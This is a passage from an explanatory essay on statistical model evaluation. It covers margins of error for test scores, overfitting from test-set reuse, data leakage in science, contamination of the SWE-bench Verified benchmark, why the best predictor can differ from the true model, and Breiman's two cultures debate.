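Freiesleben and Zezulka note that weaker versions of the conditions are sometimes enough. Successive cases in data collected over time are rarely independent, but it can be enough that the process behaves the same way throughout. The number of cases needed depends on how precise the conclusion has to be.

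### How far a score can be from the truth

Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages, shows how precision depends on the number of test cases for any loss between 0 and 1. Let Z₁ to Zₙ be the losses on the n test cases. If the researchers chose the model without using these cases, each loss has mean R, the expected error. The inequality bounds the probability that the empirical error R̂ exceeds R by ε or more.

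For any positive number s, this happens exactly when exp(s × Σ(Zᵢ − R)) is at least exp(snε). A positive quantity cannot reach a value c with a probability greater than its average divided by c, so

P(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) × E[exp(s × Σ(Zᵢ − R))]

Because the test cases are independent, the last term is a product with one factor for each case. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8). To see why, take the logarithm of a factor as s increases from zero. It starts at 0 with a slope of 0, and its curvature is always the variance of some quantity between 0 and 1, which can't exceed 1/4. The whole right-hand side is therefore at most exp(−snε + ns²/8). This is smallest when s = 4ε, which gives

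P(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The same limit applies to scores that are too low, so the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. In at least 95% of test sets of this size, the score will be within 1.4 percentage points of the expected error.

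The derivation doesn't depend on how the model works, so the margin is the same for a regression, a neural network and a doctor's judgment. This is a large part of the method's appeal. A p-value requires a model of how the data arose, but this margin requires only proper sampling and a predictive model chosen without the test cases. The margin is somewhat conservative because the bound has to hold for every possible error rate. For a model with an error near 20%, a bell-curve calculation with the same 10,000 cases would give a margin of about 0.8 points.

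Researchers usually compare several models and report the best. Suppose they fix k models before anyone looks at the test set. The probability that at least one of the k scores is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2k × exp(−2nε²). The margin becomes

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 models and 10,000 cases it is about 2.3 points. It covers all 1,000 scores at once, so it covers the best one.

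| Test cases | Margin for one model | Margin for the best of 1,000 models fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 23.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

The best model needs a wider margin because its low error is usually partly due to chance. If 1,000 models all had an expected error of 20% and made unrelated mistakes, the best of them would have an error of about 18.7% on 10,000 cases. The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so even a million models would widen it to only about 3 percentage points.

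### From punch cards to DARPA

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and recorded the 26 capital letters and ten digits as written by 50 people, 1,800 characters in all. According to Hardt and Recht, they then published poor results for a recognition method invented by Woody Bledsoe. Bledsoe thought the results were suspiciously bad and asked for the data, which Highleyman mailed to him on punch cards. Bledsoe trained his method on the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which may have been the first split into training and test data. The method got about 60% of the test characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, who received a copy of the cards, used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%.

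No writer was in both groups, so these figures are for the handwriting of new people. The ten test writers supplied only 360 characters, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points even if the characters are treated as independent, but Chow's improvement was much larger. Highleyman's 1961 dissertation included the first formal study of such splits. He had left the field by 1963, and few people remembered his data when test sets became standard in the late 1980s.

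DARPA, the research agency of the American military, did much to bring them back. Funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence because researchers had promised more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, who managed a DARPA programme on speech recognition, proposed grading projects by their performance on shared datasets curated by NIST. One of these, TIMIT, was first released in 1988 and contains recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this arrangement the Common Task Framework. Everyone gets the same training data for a concrete problem, and the organisers measure performance on data that nobody has used for training.

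Funders could now measure progress over time, and researchers came to like the system too. Hardt and Recht quote the computational linguist Kenneth Church as recalling that people who had objected to two tests a year began to evaluate themselves every hour.

### Testing on the same cases again and again

Hourly testing conflicts with the condition that test data be independent of the model. The margin for 1,000 models was calculated for a list fixed in advance. A researcher who checks a score, keeps the changes that helped and reverses the others is using the test cases to build the next model. This practice closely resembles p-hacking. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned in their 1973 textbook that it amounts to "training on the testing data" and often goes unnoticed until new samples arrive.

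*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much a test score can be inflated when the test set is also used to choose variables. The paper simulated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no model could be right more than half the time on new cases. Half of the data was used for training and half as a holdout set (another name for a test set). A simulated analyst selected variables whose correlations with the label had the same sign in both halves and passed a threshold in both, then combined them into a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout cases. That score was 13 points too high, while a model fixed in advance would have had a margin of error of 1.4 points.

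The 13 points come from many small chance correlations. If the threshold is one standard error, the chosen variables have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, so any one of them predicts those labels correctly about 50.6% of the time. When the classifier adds up 500 such variables, these correlations all favor the correct labels and accumulate, while most of the variables' other variation cancels out. Many researchers would consider this analyst careful, since every variable had to pass a check on separate data, but the analyst made the mistake of using that data again for the final score.

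Hardt and Recht describe a version in which the analyst sees only the scores, never the test cases. The analyst submits k classifiers that guess at random, then takes a majority vote of those that score above 50%. With 10,000 test cases and 1,000 random guessers, the majority vote would score about 57% on the test. With 10,000 guessers it would score about 71%, although its true accuracy is still 50%. The gap between test score and true accuracy grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas for models fixed in advance the margin of error grows only with √(ln k / n).

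The guarantee weakens because a margin that holds for any analyst must cover every model the analyst might have ended up with. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values, and the analyst may respond to each value with a different second model. Each score of the second model may then lead to a different third model, so after k rounds there are up to (n + 1)ᵏ possible models. For 1,000 rounds and 10,000 test cases, the formula gives a margin of about 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

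In practice researchers seldom come near this worst case. When researchers built new test sets for well-known image benchmarks by the original procedure, the models that did best on the old test sets also did best on the new ones, even though the newest models had had the most time to adapt to the old ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests this is partly because models in real use tend to get the same cases right and wrong, so testing a thousand of them explores far fewer possibilities than testing a thousand unrelated models would. Hardt and Recht add that researchers mostly care whether a model beats the best so far, so most scores have little influence on later work. They doubt that these two habits fully explain the result. The habits are also only conventions, and a contestant can ignore them and try to climb a leaderboard by random guessing.

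Organisers of prediction competitions guard against overfitting by keeping some data back. The film company Netflix ran a contest from 2006 to 2009 to predict its customers' ratings, and received 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half only to decide the winner. The second half was still a fresh sample, however closely the teams had fitted the leaderboard.

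Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, lets analysts reuse a single test set by limiting how much each answer reveals. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two agree to within a threshold, which was 0.04 in the experiment, the analyst receives only the training score. Otherwise the analyst receives the test score with a little random noise added. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. If no answer depends much on a single test case, an analyst can't learn the test set's chance patterns from the answers. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, though its reports could be off by up to four points. The protection ends when too many models have failed the comparison, and the number of failures allowed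 grows with the square of the test set's size.

A simpler rule, the Ladder algorithm, suits public leaderboards. As Hardt and Recht explain, it reports a new score only if the score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The contestant therefore learns nothing about the test set from most submissions.

### Leakage

Overfitting by reuse usually takes many rounds, but leakage can ruin a score in one. Leakage means that information reaches a model during development that would not be available in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types:

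| Type of leakage | How it happens |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers report the error on the training data |
| Processing before the split | They fill in missing values using the training and test cases together |
| Choosing variables before the split | They select the variables that best predict the outcome in the whole dataset |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training set and the test set |
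| Illegitimate variables | A model predicts high blood pressure partly from whether the patient takes drugs for it |
| Information from the future | The test set contains older data than the training set |
| Related cases in both sets | Tissue images from the same patient are in both sets, but the claim concerns new patients |
| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers who want to predict autism leave out the borderline cases |

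Most of these violate the independence of the test data or test on the wrong population. But a model that uses an illegitimate variable, such as the patient's blood-pressure drugs, may satisfy all three of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, and its score may accurately estimate its expected error. The prediction is still no use to a doctor who already knows about the drugs. Only someone who understands how people will use the model can detect this problem, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify their variables with knowledge of the subject.

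In 2023 they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They continue the count in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (ML is machine learning), which listed 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These figures come from 41 papers that report such errors, and the proportion of affected papers varies widely among them. One review of research in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while a medical review found them in 3 of 15. The list can't show how common leakage is overall, because it includes only reviews that found some. The total is probably too low, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. An affected paper's conclusion may still be correct, even though the evidence for it is inadequate.

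Kapoor and Narayanan then re-analysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars, all of which used a test set and published their code and data. Four of the papers claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method for yes-or-no outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four and no errors in the other eight.

In three of the four studies, the advantage of the complex models disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. In one of those three, no model did better than predicting the same outcome as the year before. In the fourth study, the complex models' lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a war than to a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

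The leak in a 2016 paper by David Muchlinski and colleagues shows how this happens. About 95% of the values in their test set were missing. They filled the gaps with software that processed the training and test cases together and also used the recorded outcomes. A country that had a civil war therefore received values typical of countries with civil wars, and the model could "predict" the war from them. Two of the other papers reused the dataset.

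Researchers testing a causal claim often fill in missing values across a whole dataset, though hardly ever when 95% are missing. This is harmless because they have no test set to keep separate, but it is an error when the purpose is prediction. Some political scientists kept doing it after they moved from explaining past wars to forecasting them. The logistic regressions that matched the complex models had been designed to explain wars.

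Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty. A model in one of them had an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval for that AUC from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's advantage over simpler models was not statistically significant. For a rare event, a test set can contain thousands of cases and still be too small, because the precision of a performance estimate depends mainly on how many of the events the set contains.

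Contests like Netflix's have less trouble with leakage because the organisers keep the test data from contestants, but a scientist normally has the entire dataset from the start. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill out a sheet of 21 questions about how they kept the test data separate, why each variable is legitimate and whether the test cases represent the population the claim is about. This would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. Reviewers can verify the answers only if they have the code and data.

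### Language models that have seen the test

Large language models learn from text collected across much of the internet, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks are also published. Test cases can therefore leak into the training data even if developers do not intend to train on a benchmark. This form of leakage is called contamination.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model is given a description of a real problem and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Human programmers had already solved every problem, and their solutions are public. OpenAI, which created the Verified version in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

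One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. The models were its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the human solution or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's identification number. Memorized information also helped in ordinary work. One set of hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name that the task description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning identified the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

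The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 82 of these (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for an excellent programmer. Some tests rejected correct solutions over details of how they were written, and others checked for features that the task description had left out. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Close to that ceiling, a higher score increasingly suggests that a model has seen the answers.

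OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming. This goes somewhat further than its evidence. It published examples of remembered solutions rather than a count of contaminated tasks, so the size of the inflation is unknown, and a model that remembers a solution may also be able to find it. But the research group Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores, also labels the benchmark as flawed. The margin of error does not account for contamination, because it assumes that the model is independent of the test cases, and more tasks from the same public sources would have the same problem.

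OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete solution. It also called for tasks that experts write privately. Keeping tasks private protects their independence, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests for faults like those in the 82 tasks. OpenAI's engineers could find those faults only because they could read the tests.

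## Why the true model and the best predictor can differ

An influential mid-twentieth-century theory in the philosophy of science treated explanations and predictions as the same kind of argument. It came close to supporting the view that a model with a low error on new cases is likely to give a true account of what causes them.

### One logical form for two purposes

The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the expanding glass leaves the mercury more room. The mercury then climbs because, as it warms, it expands much more than the glass did. Anyone who knows how glass and mercury expand, and how poorly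 glass conducts heat, can deduce both movements from the fact that a glass tube of mercury went into hot water.

Deducing an event from general laws and particular circumstances explains it if done afterwards and predicts it if done beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim described this difference as "of a pragmatic character", since the laws, circumstances and logic are the same. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. For example, a tyre bursting at high speed is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst alone.

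In philosophy, the symmetry thesis holds that every explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every prediction from laws could serve as an explanation. Salmon reviews critics' counterexamples in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*.

Suppose a storm always follows when the reading on a working barometer falls sharply. A sailor can then deduce from the reading that a storm is coming, but the reading does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. In the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example, the same law works in both directions. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and an observer can calculate either length from the other. Yet the pole explains the shadow, not the reverse. Hempel and Oppenheim's logical form can't distinguish the two calculations, because it leaves out which thing causes the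 other. Sailors also predicted the tides from the moon long before Newton, without being able to explain them. By 1965 Hempel himself considered it an open question whether every prediction could serve as an explanation.

The claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction is hard to defend when the laws are statistical. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people who have had the disease for a long time without treatment, so untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis. But only about a quarter of such people develop it, so the correct prediction for any one of them is that they will not. Salmon notes that this example, which the philosopher Michael Scriven published in 1959, does not refute the original thesis, because Hempel and Oppenheim had limited their 1948 analysis to laws without exceptions. He considers it a strong objection to a thesis that also covers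 statistical explanations.

The barometer is like the drug chart in the invented hospitals, which helped to predict deaths that the drug did not cause. In all of these examples people already know the laws or the percentages, but a researcher has to estimate them from a limited sample. Because of this, the model that explains best may not predict best, even when every variable in it is a cause.

### Noise, bias and variance

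Suppose that the outcome of a case with features x is Y = f(x) + e. Here f(x) is the true average outcome for such cases, and e is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The researcher's estimate of f, written f̂, depends on the training sample and would have been different with another sample. Shmueli gives the standard formula for the expected squared error, averaged over all possible training samples and all possible outcomes of a new case:

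E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²]

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. They come from splitting the error into the noise e, the gap between f(x) and the average estimate, and the gap between the average estimate and the actual one. Squaring the sum of these parts gives their squares, which average to the three terms, plus products of different parts. The products average to zero because the new case's noise is independent of the training sample and the estimate's deviations from its own average cancel out.

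Noise limits how accurately even a true model can predict. If a doctor knows only that a patient has untreated syphilis, the best estimate of the probability of paresis is 0.25, and the expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. To reduce that error, the doctor needs to know more about the patient.

The researcher's choices affect only the bias and variance terms of the prediction error. Knight and colleagues accepted more bias to reduce variance when they shrank the parameters of their covid-19 score.

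### When leaving out a real cause improves the forecast

Suppose that an outcome really is a weighted sum of several predictors plus noise, and that a researcher considers leaving out q of them. The model without them is false. Shmueli's appendix reports a result by Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), who showed that the false model nevertheless predicts better when

q × σ² > β₂′ X₂′ (I − H₁) X₂ β₂

X₂ contains the omitted predictors' values, with one row per case in the sample, and β₂ contains their true coefficients. The matrix H₁ replaces any variable with its best linear approximation from the predictors remaining in the model, while I leaves the variable unchanged. So (I − H₁)X₂ is the part of the omitted predictors that the remaining ones can't reproduce.

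Each additional coefficient estimated by least squares raises the variance of the fitted values, summed over the cases in the sample, by σ², no matter how important the predictor is. The left side of the inequality is therefore the variance avoided by estimating q fewer coefficients. The right side is the squared bias from leaving those predictors out, summed over the same cases.

When one of two predictors is omitted, and both are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the right side is n × β₂² × (1 − r²), where n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between the predictors. Suppose two blood markers have a correlation of 0.9, each raises an illness severity score by 0.3 per standard deviation, and the noise variance is 1. With 50 patients, the right side is 50 × 0.09 × 0.19, or about 0.86. This is less than 1, so the model with only one marker predicts better. The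 true model, with both markers, predicts better once there are at least 59 patients, and with 500 the right side is about 8.6.

The table divides these quantities by the number of patients and adds the noise of 1. It leaves out the small error in estimating the overall average, which is the same for both models.

| Patients | Both markers: variance | Both markers: expected error | One marker: variance | One marker: squared bias | One marker: expected error |
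|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 1.100 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 1.067 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 1.040 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 1.037 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 1.004 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 1.019 |

With 50 patients, the false model's advantage is only 0.003, because noise accounts for nearly all of both models' error. The inequality shows which model predicts better, but the difference may be too small to matter.

The comparison also averages over the combinations of marker values in the sample, as if the researcher were predicting new outcomes for patients with exactly the same blood results. If the markers follow bell curves, the true model starts to predict better at a sample size of about 60 for newly drawn patients too. For an unusual patient, the false model can do much worse than its average. If the first marker is one standard deviation above average and the second is one below, the two effects cancel and the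 true expected score is 0, but the model with only the first marker predicts 0.57 on average.

The one-marker model tends to give the remaining marker a coefficient of 0.57, which is the marker's own effect of 0.3 plus 0.9 × 0.3 because it stands in for the missing marker. This is why the model predicts well, but a doctor who used the coefficient to judge a drug that lowers only the remaining marker would expect nearly twice the real benefit.

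For one predictor, the inequality means that leaving the predictor out helps when its true coefficient is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. With 50 patients the standard error is about 0.32, just above 0.3. Statistical significance is a stricter criterion, since it requires an estimate about two standard errors from zero. If a predictor's true coefficient is 1.5 standard errors, including it improves the forecast on average, yet its estimate is non-significant in about two-thirds of samples. A researcher who drops every non-significant variable can therefore make a model's predictions worse.

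Shmueli lists the situations that favour the false model: very noisy data, small coefficients on the omitted predictors, highly correlated predictors, and a small sample or a narrow range of values for the omitted predictors. She quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan's 1991 warning that researchers can't validly infer that the model with the better predictions is "truer".

A model's error typically falls as the model gains parameters, then rises until there are as many parameters as training cases. Beyond that point the error often falls again, a pattern called double descent, which Del Giudice (2024) describes in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*. The best predictor may therefore be a very large model, such as a neural network, with more parameters than training cases. Such a model can have little bias and in that sense represent the phenomenon accurately, but its form is so convoluted that a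 scientist can learn little from it directly. Del Giudice adds that when the variables are well defined and meaningful, simple models often predict about as well as very large ones.

### Strong evidence and weak forecasts

The gap between significance and predictive accuracy can be much wider than in the earlier example of a highly significant blood marker whose predictions were right for only 54% of patients. Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.01 between two variables in a million records. The correlation is about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value near 10⁻²³. Yet one variable explains only 0.01% of the variance in the other, the square of the correlation. If both variables follow bell curves, a forecaster who used one to guess whether the other was above or below average would be right about 50.3% of the time.

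Danilo Bzdok, Denis Engemann and Bertrand Thirion studied how often significance and predictive accuracy diverge. *Towards Precision Medicine*, from the Montreal AI research institute Mila, summarises their work. They generated 113,400 artificial datasets of 50 to 100,000 cases, each with 40 variables, of which between one and all 40 contributed to the outcome. They also varied the noise and the correlation between variables, and in some datasets they made the true relationships curved, so that a linear model had the wrong form.

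They analysed every dataset in two ways. To test for effects, they ran an ordinary regression on all the variables and recorded the smallest p-value. To predict, they used the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They then measured out-of-sample R², the share of the variance in new cases that the model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

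The large majority of datasets had at least one variable that was significant at the 5% level, but R² in these datasets ranged from almost 0 to almost 1. Models that could predict even a little nearly always contained a significant variable. Extra noise reduced predictive accuracy more consistently than it reduced significance, while correlation between the variables affected the p-values more than the predictions. The significance and prediction analyses differed most in which variables they identified as important when samples were small or moderate. Their results matched more consistently above 1,000 cases, but some differences remained even with 10,000 or more.

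Part of the contrast arises because Bzdok and colleagues measured significance by the smallest of 40 p-values. This criterion is lenient, since even if none of 40 unrelated variables had any effect, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 in about 87% of datasets. The researchers also compared the evidence for a single variable with the accuracy of a whole model. The simulations are better evidence of why the two measures diverge than of how often they diverge in published research.

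Real data show similar gaps. In records of 189 newborn babies, Bzdok and colleagues found that three of eight measures were significantly related to birth weight, but the model explained only 8% of the variance in babies not used to fit it. In data on the lung capacity of 654 healthy people, height alone explained 74% of the variance in new cases, and adding age, sex and smoking raised this only to 76%. A forecaster could leave out smoking and lose almost no accuracy, but a doctor who wanted to protect people's lungs would still need to consider it.

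Conversely, a model can predict accurately without significant coefficients. *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach* (2026), a study of pain data, found that regressions often had non-significant coefficients but predicted moderately well. This can happen when predictors are correlated. If two blood markers rise and fall together, a regression can use their sum to predict accurately even if it can't separate their effects.

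Shmueli and Otto Koppius examined 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those 52 had properly carried out predictive modelling or testing.

### Equally accurate models, conflicting explanations

Different models built from the two markers can also predict equally well. With enough patients, a model that uses either marker alone explains 24.2% of the variance in the severity score, while the true model, which uses both, explains 25.5%. Someone who read either one-marker model as an explanation would conclude that only the marker in it matters. A method that keeps whichever marker predicts better in the sample would choose each of them half the time, although their true effects are equal in every sample.

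The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of different models that predict about equally well the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. He cited it in a broader argument for judging models by their predictions. The effect is common in practice. Del Giudice cites a 2014 comparison of 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 real datasets, in which dozens of classifiers performed equally well or nearly so on the vast majority of the datasets.

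Similar conflicts can arise between models of a single type. When several variables carry similar information, a method like the LASSO will drop or shrink some of them, and small changes in the data can determine which ones. The LASSO also tends to produce models with few variables whether or not the phenomenon has few causes, especially in small samples. Forecasters accept this because such models often predict well even when the phenomenon has many causes. But if a psychologist uses the LASSO to map the connections between symptoms and finds only a few, the small number may be a result of the method.

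D'Amour and colleagues examined these problems in 2020 under the name underspecification, in applications ranging from image recognition to language processing. A prediction task is underspecified when the training data and the test score don't determine which of many models to choose. The choice still matters, because models with the same average error can disagree about individuals and respond differently when conditions change. For a patient whose first marker is one standard deviation above average and whose second is average, the two one-marker models predict scores of 0.57 and 0. In a hospital where the two markers were unrelated, the expected error of both one-marker models would rise from about 1.02 to 1.16, while the true model's would stay at 1.

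### The prediction-explanation fallacy

Del Giudice's "prediction-explanation fallacy" is the use of a model built for prediction to explain a phenomenon, without considering how the two goals conflict. Most of his examples come from neuroscience. In one, Luo and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell men's brains from women's by the shape of the cortex, with 97% accuracy. They then identified the regions that contributed most to the classification and concluded that the main differences lay in the frontal and limbic lobes. But the method assumed that only a few regions matter, so it would have tended to select only a few even if the differences were spread across the whole cortex.

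Other researchers made the opposite mistake and treated disagreement between models as evidence that there was nothing stable to find. Eliot and colleagues (2021) reviewed about a dozen studies that predicted a person's sex from brain scans, and found that the studies differed strikingly in which features were most important. They saw this as a challenge to the idea that any particular set of features captures the core differences between male and female brains. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues (2021) trained five kinds of classifier on the same brain scans. All five were 86–90% accurate, and their scores for individual people correlated at 0.87 on average, but they relied on different brain regions. The researchers took these differences as evidence against distinct male and female types of brain. After reading an early version of Del Giudice's paper, they acknowledged the problem and partly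 revised their analysis.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett made a similar argument about emotions. She holds that the brain has no dedicated mechanism for each emotion. Several teams had trained models to recognise emotions from brain activity, and the patterns that distinguished emotions in one study did not reappear in the others. Barrett cited this as support for her theory. Del Giudice replies that models optimised for prediction will often select different regions even if the underlying activity is the same every time. The studies also had only 10 to 48 participants, which makes the selection even less stable.

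The blood markers show that his objection is sound, since a method can choose different markers in different samples even though the markers' effects never change. But the objection leaves the scientific question open, because we would expect unstable models whether the brain has consistent patterns that many regions share or no consistent patterns. Del Giudice accepts this and says that Barrett's theory may well be the better one. He also notes that a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion, so Luo and colleagues could be right about the frontal lobe.

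Researchers can avoid the fallacy without giving up predictive models. Anderson and colleagues (2019) trained models that classified brains by sex with 93% accuracy, but used a separate descriptive analysis to map the differences. Sepehrband and colleagues (2018) ran a predictive model and a conventional one side by side. The results mostly matched, but several regions that helped the predictive model showed no significant difference between the sexes in the conventional one. Those regions may interact in ways that a simple model can't capture, so they are worth studying further.

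### When the gap closes

More data removes the part of the gap that comes from estimation. In the inequality, the error avoided by leaving out q predictors stays at q × σ², while the error added grows roughly in proportion to the number of cases. Including a predictor therefore eventually improves predictions if it has a real effect that the others can't fully reproduce. With about 6,000 patients, including the second marker would improve predictions even if its coefficient were 0.03, a tenth of its original size. Reducing the noise has the same effect as adding cases.

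Assumptions that match the phenomenon also help. If only a few of many variables have any effect, the LASSO can filter out chance correlations and produce a model that both predicts well and identifies the right variables. The researcher needs some independent reason to believe that few variables matter, since the LASSO will often select only a few even when many do.

Other parts of the gap remain however large the sample is. With unlimited data, the best predictor by squared error is the true average outcome for cases with the same recorded features. This average reflects every association in the population, causal or not, so the barometer still helps forecast storms and the drug chart still helps forecast deaths.

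Measurement error has a similar effect. Suppose the severity of a disease causes deaths, but doctors record severity so crudely that the record correlates at only 0.7 with the true severity. The disease also causes a harmless rash, which correlates at 0.9 with the true severity and which doctors record exactly. If the rash is related to death only through severity, it will predict deaths better than the recorded severity does, however many patients are studied.

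Randomising a treatment removes the causal part of the gap for that treatment. In a large trial, the difference in outcomes between the treated and untreated groups is both a good prediction for each group and an estimate of the treatment's effect. This does not extend to other variables in the model, such as a patient's blood results, because nobody assigned those at random.

For ordinary records, Del Giudice recommends examining a set of accurate models instead of only the best one. Researchers can measure how important each variable is across the set and look for pairs in which one variable becomes important only when the other does not. In the blood marker example, this would show that either marker can replace the other, but not whether either one affects the illness. These measures contain no information about causes, which Del Giudice says only explicit causal reasoning can supply.

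Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate dimensions and wants researchers to report both for every model. Comparing a theory's predictions with those of the best available predictive model gives a rough idea of how much the theory is missing. If the theory predicts almost as well, there may be little left to learn from the recorded variables. If it predicts much worse, the predictive model may be using a cause that the theory omits, or a variable that, like the barometer, predicts the outcome without causing it.

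## Breiman's case for predictive accuracy and the replies to it

Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities of a model, but Leo Breiman thought that accuracy was the best evidence that a model had captured how the world works. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he divided data analysts into two cultures. The data modelling culture, to which he assigned 98% of statisticians, assumes that the data came from a random process of a stated form, such as a linear regression, and estimates its parameters. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the process as unknown and looks for any function of the inputs that predicts the outcome well.

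Breiman gave up a university post in probability theory and spent thirteen years as a consultant. For the American Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to forecast the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, but failed because the forecasts gave too many false alarms. He did better with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and detected chlorine in chemical compounds with 95% accuracy. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the man first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

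Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from a data model are about the model and may not be true of nature, and that the usual checks seldom reveal that the model is wrong. He held that accuracy on new cases measures how well a model imitates nature, and that researchers should therefore find the most accurate model first and interpret it afterwards. The journal printed replies by David Cox, Bradley Efron, Bruce Hoadley and Emanuel Parzen, along with Breiman's rejoinder. Statisticians are still arguing about each of these claims.

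### The model's mechanism and nature's

Breiman described a study of whether a university paid its female staff less. A well-known statistician regressed salary on gender and on measures of academic performance, such as publications and teaching record. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the analysis focused on the model instead of the problem. He asked whether the data could answer the question at all, and whether a significance test made sense when the sample was the entire population.

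Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, replies that Breiman held models to an unnecessary standard, because a statistical model can describe regularity and variability for some purpose without being a literal account of how the data arose. Kass's example is a 1964 study by Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace of the *Federalist* papers, essays of the 1780s in support of the American constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace counted 165 selected words in papers of known authorship and fitted a probability distribution to each author's use of each word. Nobody supposes that Madison chose his words by drawing from a distribution. They then tested their result by checking whether a few words had too much influence, whether it mattered that some words tend to occur together, and whether simpler methods agreed.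 The evidence for Madison was decisive for ten papers and strong for the other two.

Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, goes further and calls the idea of a "data mechanism" a holdover from traditional theory, because there is typically no such mechanism to discover when researchers apply their findings to new cases and new circumstances. He also faults Breiman for dismissing Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior probabilities. Gelman argues that these methods don't require anyone to believe the model, and that they limit how much a complicated model fits noise, as Breiman's own algorithms do.

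Kass's defence works well for the *Federalist* papers, where many different analyses led to the same author. It helps less with the salary study, where the conclusion was a coefficient that another plausible equation might have changed. Breiman accepted in his rejoinder that simple data models are useful when the science is known well enough to fix their form, or when there are too few data for anything else.

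### Checks that a wrong model can pass

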